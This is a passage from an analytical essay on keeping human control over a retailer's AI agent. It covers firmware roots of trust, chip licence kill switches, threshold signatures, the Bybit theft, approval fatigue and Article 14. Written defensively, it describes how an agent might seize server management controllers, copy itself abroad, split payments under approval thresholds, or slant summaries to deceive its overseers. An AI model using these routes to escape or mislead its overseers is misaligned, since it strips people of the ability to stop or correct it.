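The devices were equally weak before and after the review, and only the number of people who knew about it had changed. An administrator who relied on the earlier figure would therefore have underestimated the danger on the internet more than tenfold. The internet figure is also too low, because over a fifth of the devices were decoys set up to attract attackers. Excluding them raises it to about 29 per cent, much the same as inside companies.

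AI did much of the searching. Moore's team used 38 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in one month, about half of them to measure how widespread the flaws were. They took apart 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and confirmed 123 findings, 23 of them critical or high in severity. The work took trial and error, and the team also wrote up 396 failed experiments. But a capable agent with a budget and access to the retailer's servers could attempt something similar.

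Such an agent might not need a new flaw, because on many servers, software with full control of the main operating system can also administer the controller without a separate password. Companies that rent out whole servers switch this channel off, according to Moore, and the retailer should do the same on every machine its agent runs. It should also put the controllers on a network that the agent can't reach.

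The directors can run the gate on a small machine that has no management controller, because checking a few hundred payments a week takes very little computing power. They can't avoid controllers on the agent's own servers, where the controller is also the usual way to cut the power remotely. If the agent took over the controllers, a director would have to drive to the data centre and unplug the servers, unless a separate circuit could switch them off.

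### Which assumption broke

| Case | Assumption that failed | Who could exploit it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkm8 | The permanent code has no serious flaw | Anyone holding the phone | None for existing phones |
| Intel CVE-2019-0090 | The permanent code guards its own memory from the start | Anyone controlling certain other chipset components | Firmware blocks known routes; only newer chips remove the flaw |
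| AMD CVE-2024-56161 | A genuine signature fits only one patch | The machine's administrator | New firmware from each computer maker, from 79 days after the report |
| MSI leak | Only the computer maker has the private key | Anyone with the key and a way to write firmware | None where fuses hold the key's hash |
| Supermicro | The signature covers everything that will run | The controller's administrator | Three rounds of fixes over a year |
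| Moore's review | A controller obeys only people with a password | Anyone on the same network | Depends on the vendor; the management standard itself requires one weakness from 2013 |

The unfixable failures, checkm8 and the MSI leak, mostly require physical access or another flaw to exploit. The failures that an agent with administrator rights could easily exploit generally have fixes, though these came late. This is fairly reassuring for a retailer that installs updates promptly and keeps people away from the gate's machine. However, it is weak evidence of a general rule, because these are well-known cases rather than a representative sample.

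None of the six cases involved breaking the mathematics of signatures or hashes. AMD's came closest, and the mistake there was using a function for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Premise 6's claim about forging signatures is therefore sound for the algorithms, but much less sound for the chips and companies that use them.

### Open roots of trust

AMD made a kind of mistake that cryptographers recognise, but for years outsiders could not read the code that contained it. Two projects try to change this by publishing the whole design of a root of trust, from the circuits to the boot ROM.

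OpenTitan is a design for a separate security chip, intended for machines such as Chromebooks and servers. Google started it with several partners in 2019, and Nuvoton began manufacturing it commercially in 2025. Caliptra, founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block that chip makers build into their own processors and GPUs. It checks and measures the first firmware to run and holds the key with which the chip identifies itself. Because Caliptra has to be designed into the chip, the retailer can't add it to servers it already owns.

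The large AI companies already use hardware roots of trust, though not necessarily open ones. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty*, a 2026 article in dotmagazine, calls such hardware a foundational requirement for serious AI work. Its comparison includes Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, Google's TPU v5p with its Titan security chip, and Microsoft's Cerberus system. Titan is Google's own earlier design, and outsiders can't inspect it the way they can inspect OpenTitan.

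Publishing a chip's design helps most before the chip is made, when reviewers can find flaws in the boot ROM and the company can still fix them. A small published program is also a realistic target for a formal proof. Once the chips are on sale, attackers can read the same design, and the owner of a flawed chip, like the owner of an iPhone X, cannot patch the boot ROM. Cheap AI bug-finding helps reviewers and attackers alike. A company that had the best available models search the boot ROM before manufacture would have an advantage over later attackers, but only until much better models appeared.

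Both projects also improve the handling of keys. Caliptra supports several manufacturer keys and lets the manufacturer retire one by burning a fuse, which would have allowed MSI to retire its leaked key. OpenTitan separates the chip maker's keys from the owner's, so the two directors could decide which software the chip accepts above its lowest layer. A manufacturer can still leak its keys, however, and a spare key helps only if it was not stolen too.

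Publishing a design also does not show that the chip in the server matches it. The directors could read every line of OpenTitan and would still have to trust that the factory built the chip to that design, since checking a finished chip means destroying it or examining it with equipment that few laboratories own.

The largest gap is that these chips don't check whether signed firmware is secure. An open root of trust can establish that a management controller started exactly the firmware its manufacturer signed. Most of the flaws that Moore's team confirmed were in manufacturer-signed firmware, so a controller with a perfect root of trust would have started, measured and attested that firmware correctly, and an intruder could still have logged in without a password.

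## AI chips that run only with a human-signed licence

The retailer's gate can block every payment the agent requests, but it can't stop the agent from running. If the agent had copied itself to a rented server abroad, the directors' stop order would cut off the copy's access to the company's bank account, but the copy could keep working on something else. Some researchers therefore propose putting a root of trust in the AI chips themselves. A chip would run only while it held a recent human-signed licence, so the signers would control all of an AI system's computing, not just individual actions.

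### The licence cycle

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, calls this the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch. Each block performs a small job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or sending data in the right direction, and does it only while it has an allowance:

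1. The block generates a random number (a nonce), and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation that the block lets through reduces the allowance by one.
5. At zero the block stops doing its job, and the chip no longer gives correct results.

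The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a stolen chip won't work once it has been unplugged. The nonce prevents anyone from using a licence twice, just as it kept an old attestation from passing as a new one. The block treats everything outside itself as untrusted, so even an AI system could carry the messages but couldn't forge a licence.

Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, but mentions national regulators or a group of countries. The retailer probably rents the computing power for its agent, so people its two directors have never met would control the chips, and the directors would have no say over the licences.

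### Why the signal has to keep arriving

A chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block a remote "off" command by disconnecting the network. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that a licence that expires is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. A chip with such a licence follows the fail-closed rule, so an owner who blocks the authoriser's messages only makes it stop sooner.

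The authoriser can't stop a chip immediately, only withhold its next licence, so the chip can keep running until its current licence is used up. The allowance counts operations, not hours, so a licence that covers one day at full speed lasts two days at half speed. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate work, but this would also give an AI system days to act after people had decided to stop it. Someone in the data centre could stop it much faster by cutting the power. Petrie accepts that physical control is the most straightforward method, and intends the off-switch for chips that are stolen, smuggled or installed where there is little oversight.

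Stopping a whole chip is also a crude response. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that many threats don't require a complete halt, and that a halt would disrupt other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that slows AI down by degrees instead.

### Ten thousand blocks on one chip

Most of a security block is the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have built one with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors per gate comes to 36,000 transistors. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block and compares the total with Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

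- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent of the chip

The nonces also have to be long enough never to repeat. In a footnote, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years. That makes about 3.65 trillion licences, but the footnote gives 36 trillion, which would fit the 10,000 blocks Petrie uses elsewhere. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10^26 for the smaller number and 1 in 10^25 for the larger. In both cases, an attacker has no realistic chance of reusing an old licence, provided the nonces are random.

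Petrie's design uses many blocks so that disabling a single check doesn't unlock the chip. An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to break into a computer system, but here they have to disable most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose an attacker can safely disable one block 99.9 per cent of the time (an invented figure). If the attempts are independent and every block has to be disabled, the chance of unlocking a chip with 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The attacker would have to repeat the whole process for each chip.

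That calculation covers attacks that physically alter one block at a time. It is no help against failures that the blocks share:

- **One design.** A logic error in the block would be present in all 10,000 copies. The chip might also have a route for calculations that passes through no block at all.
- **One signing key.** A thief with the authoriser's private key could license every chip that accepts it. The matching public key is part of the wiring, so the authoriser couldn't make chips already sold reject the stolen key, any more than MSI could after its leak. If the authoriser instead lost every copy of the key, all the chips would stop for good.
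- **One supply chain.** Somebody at the design company or the factory could add a backdoor to every block.

Petrie offers a partial answer to each of these. A chip could contain several kinds of block that rely on different assumptions. Some could use a counter instead of random numbers, and others could use no public-key cryptography. Each licence could require signatures from several parties, and different batches of chips could have different keys. Auditors could examine the final design, then take apart a sample of finished chips to compare with it.

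The audit would be the hardest part. A block with 9,000 gates is small enough for people to verify thoroughly, as premise 1 requires. But premise 2 also requires someone to show that every useful calculation on a chip with 80 billion transistors passes through one of these blocks.

The design is still only a proposal, and Petrie reports no prototype or test results. The 0.5 per cent figure covers only transistors, not the work of fitting thousands of blocks into a crowded layout. Operators of secretive data centres may also object to sending out the nonces, because random numbers look just like encrypted data and guards at a sealed site couldn't tell whether stolen secrets were leaving with them. Petrie puts the nonces at roughly 10 kB, but 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would produce 160 kB per chip in each round. Even if a chip maker adopted the design tomorrow, the new chips would take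 years to arrive and longer to replace the old ones.

### A version in firmware

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) had earlier proposed a licence check that would be much quicker to introduce, because a manufacturer could add it to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that specifies a chip, a serial number and a number of clock cycles. The chip accepts a licence only if the serial number is higher than any it has used before. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last nearly eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

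The chip needs three features for this: a firmware signature check, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and a little permanent memory that its owner can't alter. Nvidia's published description of the H100 suggests that it has all three. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months, that existing chips could have the mechanism within a year, and that new hardware would take two to four years.

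The firmware version does not present an attacker with 10,000 separate obstacles. One flaw in one signed release would unlock every chip that could still run that release, and the manufacturer's signing key becomes as valuable to a thief as the regulator's. Manufacturers have often signed faulty firmware or leaked their keys, so a capable opponent would probably defeat this version before long. It could still make smuggled chips unreliable enough to lose much of their value, which is mostly what Petrie wanted from it.

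### A sealed box with a supervisor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let the authoriser set detailed rules for a chip as well as stop it. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors everything that goes in or out. Trying to open the enclosure erases the chips' secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

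The guarantee processor could sign statements about the chip's work, for example that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking any training run above a limit unless several governments have signed a licence for it. The processor could require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if none arrived, so people would have to keep renewing the rules.

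This flexibility makes the trusted part larger. A security block only has to check a signature and count, while the guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer that has to interpret what the AI chip is doing. The processor also can't determine some facts. Petrie and colleagues give the example of whether someone using a model to search software for flaws means to repair or exploit them. A developer might also evade a limit on model size by splitting one large system into several smaller models that each look permissible.

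FlexHEG has not been built either, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as conceptual. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers less demanding versions, including retrofitted hardware and firmware-only changes.

### The argument over a built-in switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make the broadest case for such mechanisms. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, and they want a worldwide halt to its development. They argue that even people who disagree should want the ability to halt, because the power to monitor and restrict AI development would also help against terrorism and international instability. They want to build the technical and legal means for a halt in advance,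 including control over chips.

Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, rejects the idea outright. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia published the post in August 2025, after China's internet regulator had demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chips, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied the allegation, which gave it a commercial reason to oppose kill switches of every kind, though its arguments may still be right.

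One of them concerns the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and that gave the government a way to read people's messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The comparison is only partly fair. A stolen Clipper key could expose private messages, while a stolen licence key would let chips run without permission but would not reveal anyone's data. Petrie's design would also be public, whereas much of Nvidia's post is about secret controls.

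Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is a better argument. Its chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. If an attacker disabled the licensing service, or a government ordered it to refuse a particular country, the affected chips would stop within days. The thousands of redundant blocks that prevent unlicensed use would also prevent owners, such as hospitals, from restarting them. Lawmakers could limit the damage by requiring the switch only in chips for large AI data centres, but those chips also do other work.

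The power to withhold a licence can be abused even when the technology works perfectly. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse", since whoever sets the rules gains great power over chip owners at little cost. They suggest requiring several states to approve every rule, and guaranteeing a "bill of rights" that no authority could take away, under which small clusters and approved models could always keep running.

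The baseline protects owners but weakens the off-switch. An AI system small enough to run within the baseline could keep running after every authority had refused it a licence. Nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline either, because owners would not need to install the correction. No design can both let an authority stop everything and guarantee owners some computing that no authority can shut down.

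Even the strictest version would not control chips that lack the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues expect it to govern only the largest AI projects, because determined people will always find some unrestricted computing. That may be enough to stop someone from secretly training a very large model, but it would help much less against an agent that needs only a few older chips or one that misbehaves while its licence is valid.

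### Where the law stands

The closest US bill to such a mechanism is the Chip Security Act, which mainly concerns where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, with a matching House bill from Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It aims to catch AI chips on their way to China in breach of export controls. Foster had told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting, but the Act does not require an operating licence.

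Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections count, so Commerce could comply without any change to the chips. Rehman argues that the inspections should be unannounced, because owners who know the date can move chips beforehand.

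The Chip Security Act is close to passing. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists the Act among those bills and describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

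The usual technical way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A computer at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds, round trip, can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting its signing key and answering from somewhere closer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to identify most countries, but not a particular building.

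In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It gave no start date. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location partly from signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

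A location check can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it doesn't let anyone stop the chip from running. Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. The licence would work as an off-switch only if it had to be renewed often enough, because a chip that had to pass only one check could run indefinitely afterwards.

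## Whether the people who hold the keys decide

A chip with a licence check and a gate with signed rules can both confirm that the right keys signed a message, but not that anybody read it. Premise 7 requires the key holders to make a real decision, which depends on three conditions:

- They see the request that their keys will sign, and not a substitute.
- They understand what will happen if they approve it.
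- They are free to refuse it.

The usual way to strengthen human control is to require more people to sign. This defends well against stolen keys but helps much less with these three conditions.

### Threshold signatures

A threshold signature needs at least k of n key holders to sign. The simplest kind gives each holder an ordinary key, and the gate counts the valid signatures. Another kind splits a single private key into shares, so that any k holders can sign without anyone reassembling the key.

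Splitting a key three ways works because three points determine a parabola and two don't. Suppose the private key is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to use it. The software picks a random parabola with the value 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 2x + x². It gives the holders the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Holders 1, 2 and 3 could recover the key from their shares:

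- 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7

They can also sign without recovering it. Take a toy scheme in which a signature is the key multiplied by the message's hash. If the hash is 4, the three holders' devices compute 40, 60 and 88, and the same weights combine these into the full signature:

- 3 × 40 − 3 × 60 + 88 = 28 = 7 × 4

Anyone could divide 28 by 4 to get this key, so real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody can practically reverse.

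Suppose thieves steal each of the five keys independently with probability 0.1 (an invented figure). The chance that they get at least three is:

- 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if a single person held the only key. The drawback is that lost keys can lock everyone out. The table is also based on an assumed probability of 0.1 that a holder loses any given key.

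| Signatures needed | Thieves get enough keys | Too few keys remain to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 2 (the retailer) | 1% | 19% |

On these figures, the retailer's rule that both directors must sign is a poor choice. Requiring signatures from three of five keyholders would protect it about as well against theft, with far less risk that nobody could ever change the gate's rules again. The retailer is right, though, to accept a stop order from either director. A thief with one key could halt payments, but the directors would lose the power to stop the agent only if both lost their keys.

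The figures for theft assume that the thefts are independent. If all five holders read requests on the same web page, an attacker who falsifies that page doesn't need to steal any keys, because the holders will sign the wrong request themselves. If the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of falsifying the page, the chance of takeover is 5 per cent whether the gate requires three signatures or five. If each holder instead had a separate screen, and the attacker had an independent 5 per cent chance of falsifying each one, the chance of deceiving at least three holders would be about 0.1 per cent.

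### The internet's root key

The best-known example of shared control is the key that protects the internet's directory of names. When a browser looks up a bank's address, digital signatures can show that the answer is genuine. Those signatures form a chain that starts from this one key, the root zone's key-signing key. Its operator, an affiliate of the nonprofit ICANN, has used it in public ceremonies since 2010.

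The key is kept in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the outside participants, explains that a module can destroy the key if it detects tampering. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside "crypto officers" to activate a module, and none of them may be affiliated with the organisations that run the root. A separate group of seven holds shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five can restore that key. Each module contains the whole signing key, so this is not a split-key threshold signature.

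IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes a typical signing:

1. Two members of staff, who each know the combination to only one safe, open the safes that hold the equipment and the officers' cards.
2. Each officer's deposit box opens only with two keys, one from the officer and one from the ceremony's administrator.
3. Three officers' cards activate the module.
4. Staff load the list of keys to be signed and check that it is genuine. Software can do this by tracing the list to the previous one. Otherwise, a representative of the company that sent the list, whom the participants know, reads out its hash in person or over a loudspeaker.
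5. The module signs, and the witnesses attest that everyone followed the script.

The scripts, logs and photographs are public, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Information*.

The ceremonies come close to meeting all three conditions. The representative reads out the hash, so nobody has to rely on a single screen. The operator may use the key only to sign the root's own set of keys or to prove that it has the key, so every ceremony has much the same purpose and a departure from the script would stand out. No contract obliges the officers to take part, so they can refuse.

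Shared control has also caused delays. In February 2020, staff couldn't open a safe the day before a ceremony, and IANA announced a delay (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). The Register (2020) reports that a locksmith had to drill out the lock. Three days after the planned date, Davies announced that the safe was open (*Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020).

The pandemic was a harder test because the officers couldn't travel. Without another ceremony, the existing signatures would have run out and checks on signed names would have started to fail in July 2020, according to Domain Incite. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that four outside representatives sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who stood in for them. For that one ceremony, the operator's own employees therefore had more than the three sets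 of credentials they needed. This was done openly and with the officers' consent, but it shows how quickly a deadline can put shared control back into one organisation's hands. The plan was to sign enough for nine months at once, to reduce the risk of a repeat.

The operator can also replace the root key, which computer makers often can't do when their keys leak. It published a new key on 11 January 2025, and signing with that key began on 11 October 2026. ICANN found that more than 95 per cent of the systems that report their status had adopted the new key before the change. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says that ICANN completed the change as planned, despite reports of some affected systems. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

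### Valid signatures on a false transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet at the exchange Bybit. A program on the Ethereum blockchain controlled the wallet and required valid signatures from at least three of Bybit's authorised signers. The thieves didn't steal any of the signers' keys.

The thieves attacked a supplier's website, Safe, where the signers reviewed transactions. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that investigators traced the attack to a Safe developer's computer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the altered site worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. It concludes that the signers saw a routine transfer on the site, but used their keys to sign an order replacing the program that controlled the wallet. The new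 program let the thieves empty the wallet.

The signers also had hardware wallets, small devices that hold a key and may have their own screen. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, they approved the transaction without checking its full details on these devices. But that check would have been difficult. Some devices can't display such a transaction. Rivas and colleagues show that on those that can, the real and false versions both appeared mainly as long strings of characters. The most important difference was a single digit for the type of operation, and Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type as the false one in January.

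So the signers did not see the real request on the website and probably could not have understood it on the device. They could have refused but had no obvious reason to. Requiring five signatures would not have helped if the two extra signers had used the same site.

The wallet's design made this worse, because the same kind of approval could either move money or replace the wallet's program. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler program that only made transfers, and automatically checked every transaction against fixed policies. The retailer's gate already separates the two powers, since no payment request can change its rules. An attacker would have to deceive the directors about a rule change, so the directors most need a reliable screen when they approve those changes.

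### What you see is what you sign

A person approves what a screen shows, but the bytes being signed may differ from it. Cryptographers call the goal of making the two match "what you see is what you sign". The usual method is a trusted display, a screen controlled by the same small device that holds the key. The device translates the bytes it receives into words, shows them and signs only after the holder presses a button. Malicious software on the holder's laptop can send the device a false request, but can't change how the device displays it.

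The program that translates the bytes is then part of the trusted computing base. It has to interpret the request, and this can fail, as it did at Bybit. The wallets there followed a standard for readable messages, but the standard provided no way to explain an instruction inside another.

An ordinary rule change for the retailer, such as "Raise the daily ceiling from €50,000 to €60,000", fits on a device the size of a matchbox, but a new version of the gate, with three thousand lines of code, doesn't. The device could show the program's hash for the directors to compare with one that a reviewer reads to them over the phone, as in the root ceremonies. They would still rely on the reviewer to tell them what the program does.

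### How often people approve

A reliable screen helps only if people read it. Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when a program asks for approval so often that users stop paying close attention.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most were presumably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let some commands run automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

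In an experiment Anthropic ran, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier checking the same commands blocked 89 per cent of them.

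The overlap between the classifier and the testers is more worrying for premise 7. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so giving both a veto would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic was studying its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had nothing of their own to lose. A finance director approving a new bank account would probably be more careful. But the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and 13.6 per cent would have to improve a great deal to be acceptable.

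If key holders were that inattentive, each independently approving a dangerous request 86.4 per cent of the time, adding more of them could make things worse.

- One person alone approves it 86 per cent of the time.
- Two directors who must both sign approve it 75 per cent of the time.
- At least three of five holders approve it 98 per cent of the time.

The three-of-five rule does worst because a request can succeed even if two holders refuse it. The retailer could lower the figure to 48 per cent by adding a waiting period in which any of the five holders can veto a change. But one uncooperative or compromised holder could then block every change.

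Besides being inattentive, people tend to accept a machine's advice over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the relevant events, while those with a highly reliable aid responded correctly to only 59 per cent of the events that the aid failed to point out.

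Expertise helps people resist a machine's wrong suggestions, but not enough. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main set. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

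Both experiments suggest that a better agent could be harder to supervise. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the accuracy-trust paradox, in which people come to trust an accurate system and are then less likely to notice when it fails. An agent that meant to deceive the directors could exploit this by being consistently reliable until it had something important to hide.

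### Changes that only another AI can summarise

Suppose the agent proposes a 40-page plan for moving the retailer's servers, or a change to 20,000 lines of code. The directors can't check either one in an afternoon, so they will read a summary. If the agent wrote the summary, it has chosen what the directors see, as the attackers chose what Bybit's signers saw by altering the website.

They could ask a different AI system to write it. That helps against simple mistakes, such as one Anthropic describes from its own offices. Somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check flagged the mismatch, which a person who didn't know the role names could easily have missed.

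But the second system is then part of the trusted computing base, and nobody can verify it as they could a small gate. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, and after improvements the classifier still missed 7 per cent of them. Anthropic rightly warns that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, but the ordinary rate wouldn't apply to an agent that wanted to mislead the directors. Summaries from several companies' models would be better, provided the models don't share blind spots.

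A more promising approach is to change what people have to approve. For a new version of the gate, the directors can approve a short theorem and have the proof checker check the code against it. They can also let the agent carry out a long plan in stages, with fixed limits on each stage and a tested way to undo it. Neither method works for every plan. No proof can establish that a new supplier is honest, and some actions, such as sending customers' data to another company, can't be undone.

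### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the relevant part of the AI Act. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which their providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
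- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26 also requires companies using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The guide warns that overrides can fail in practice because staff first have to escalate them.

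None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
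| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The retailer's agent probably won't be covered at all, because paying invoices and running servers for a shop are not among the listed uses.

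Article 14's requirements match the three conditions fairly well, and it goes further than most company policies by naming automation bias. But awareness of a bias doesn't remove it, and the article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. It also doesn't specifically require a screen that the AI system can't alter, or a stop button that works whatever the system does. A provider could meet much of Article 14 with good training and a clear interface, and its overseers could still approve a harmful action because their screens misrepresented it, as Bybit's signers did.

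### Reserving people for a few decisions

A sensible response to approval fatigue is to let software handle the hundreds of small approvals so that people can concentrate on the few high-stakes decisions. For example, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the automated check handle all his coding but personally reviews anything that affects other teams.

Some evidence supports the reply. Anthropic's testers did better before they had seen many requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so they seem to take larger questions more seriously. They may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste, though, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one. The root-key ceremonies normally take place four times a year, and everyone involved prepares for them.

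Bybit is the main counterexample, since moving a large sum out of secure storage is the kind of decision people are supposed to control. Fewer requests give people time to check each one, but they still need a reliable screen and a request they can understand. Even early in their sessions, the testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands.

Somebody also has to choose which decisions count as important. If the agent makes that choice, it can avoid human review by calling a decision routine. A fixed rule is safer, but the agent can get around it by dividing a large action into small ones. Five payments of €9,900 a day would stay within the gate's €10,000 approval threshold and €50,000 daily ceiling, but would total almost €1.5 million in 30 days. The directors could add a monthly limit for each supplier, which a gate can easily enforce. It is much harder to write a rule that detects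 when fifty harmless-looking software changes add up to a dangerous one.

The reply therefore works best for decisions that a simple rule can identify and a small screen can display. At the retailer, these include changing a limit, adding an approved account, replacing the gate and installing a new model as the agent. There might be only a few each month. To test the directors, a colleague could occasionally submit a false request that looks real but can't take effect. If the directors caught all of the first 20, they could be 95 per cent confident that they missed fewer than about 14 per cent of such requests. This would be weak evidence of how well they would catch requests written by an agent better at deception than their colleague.

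## Whether control lasts when the AI is the more capable party

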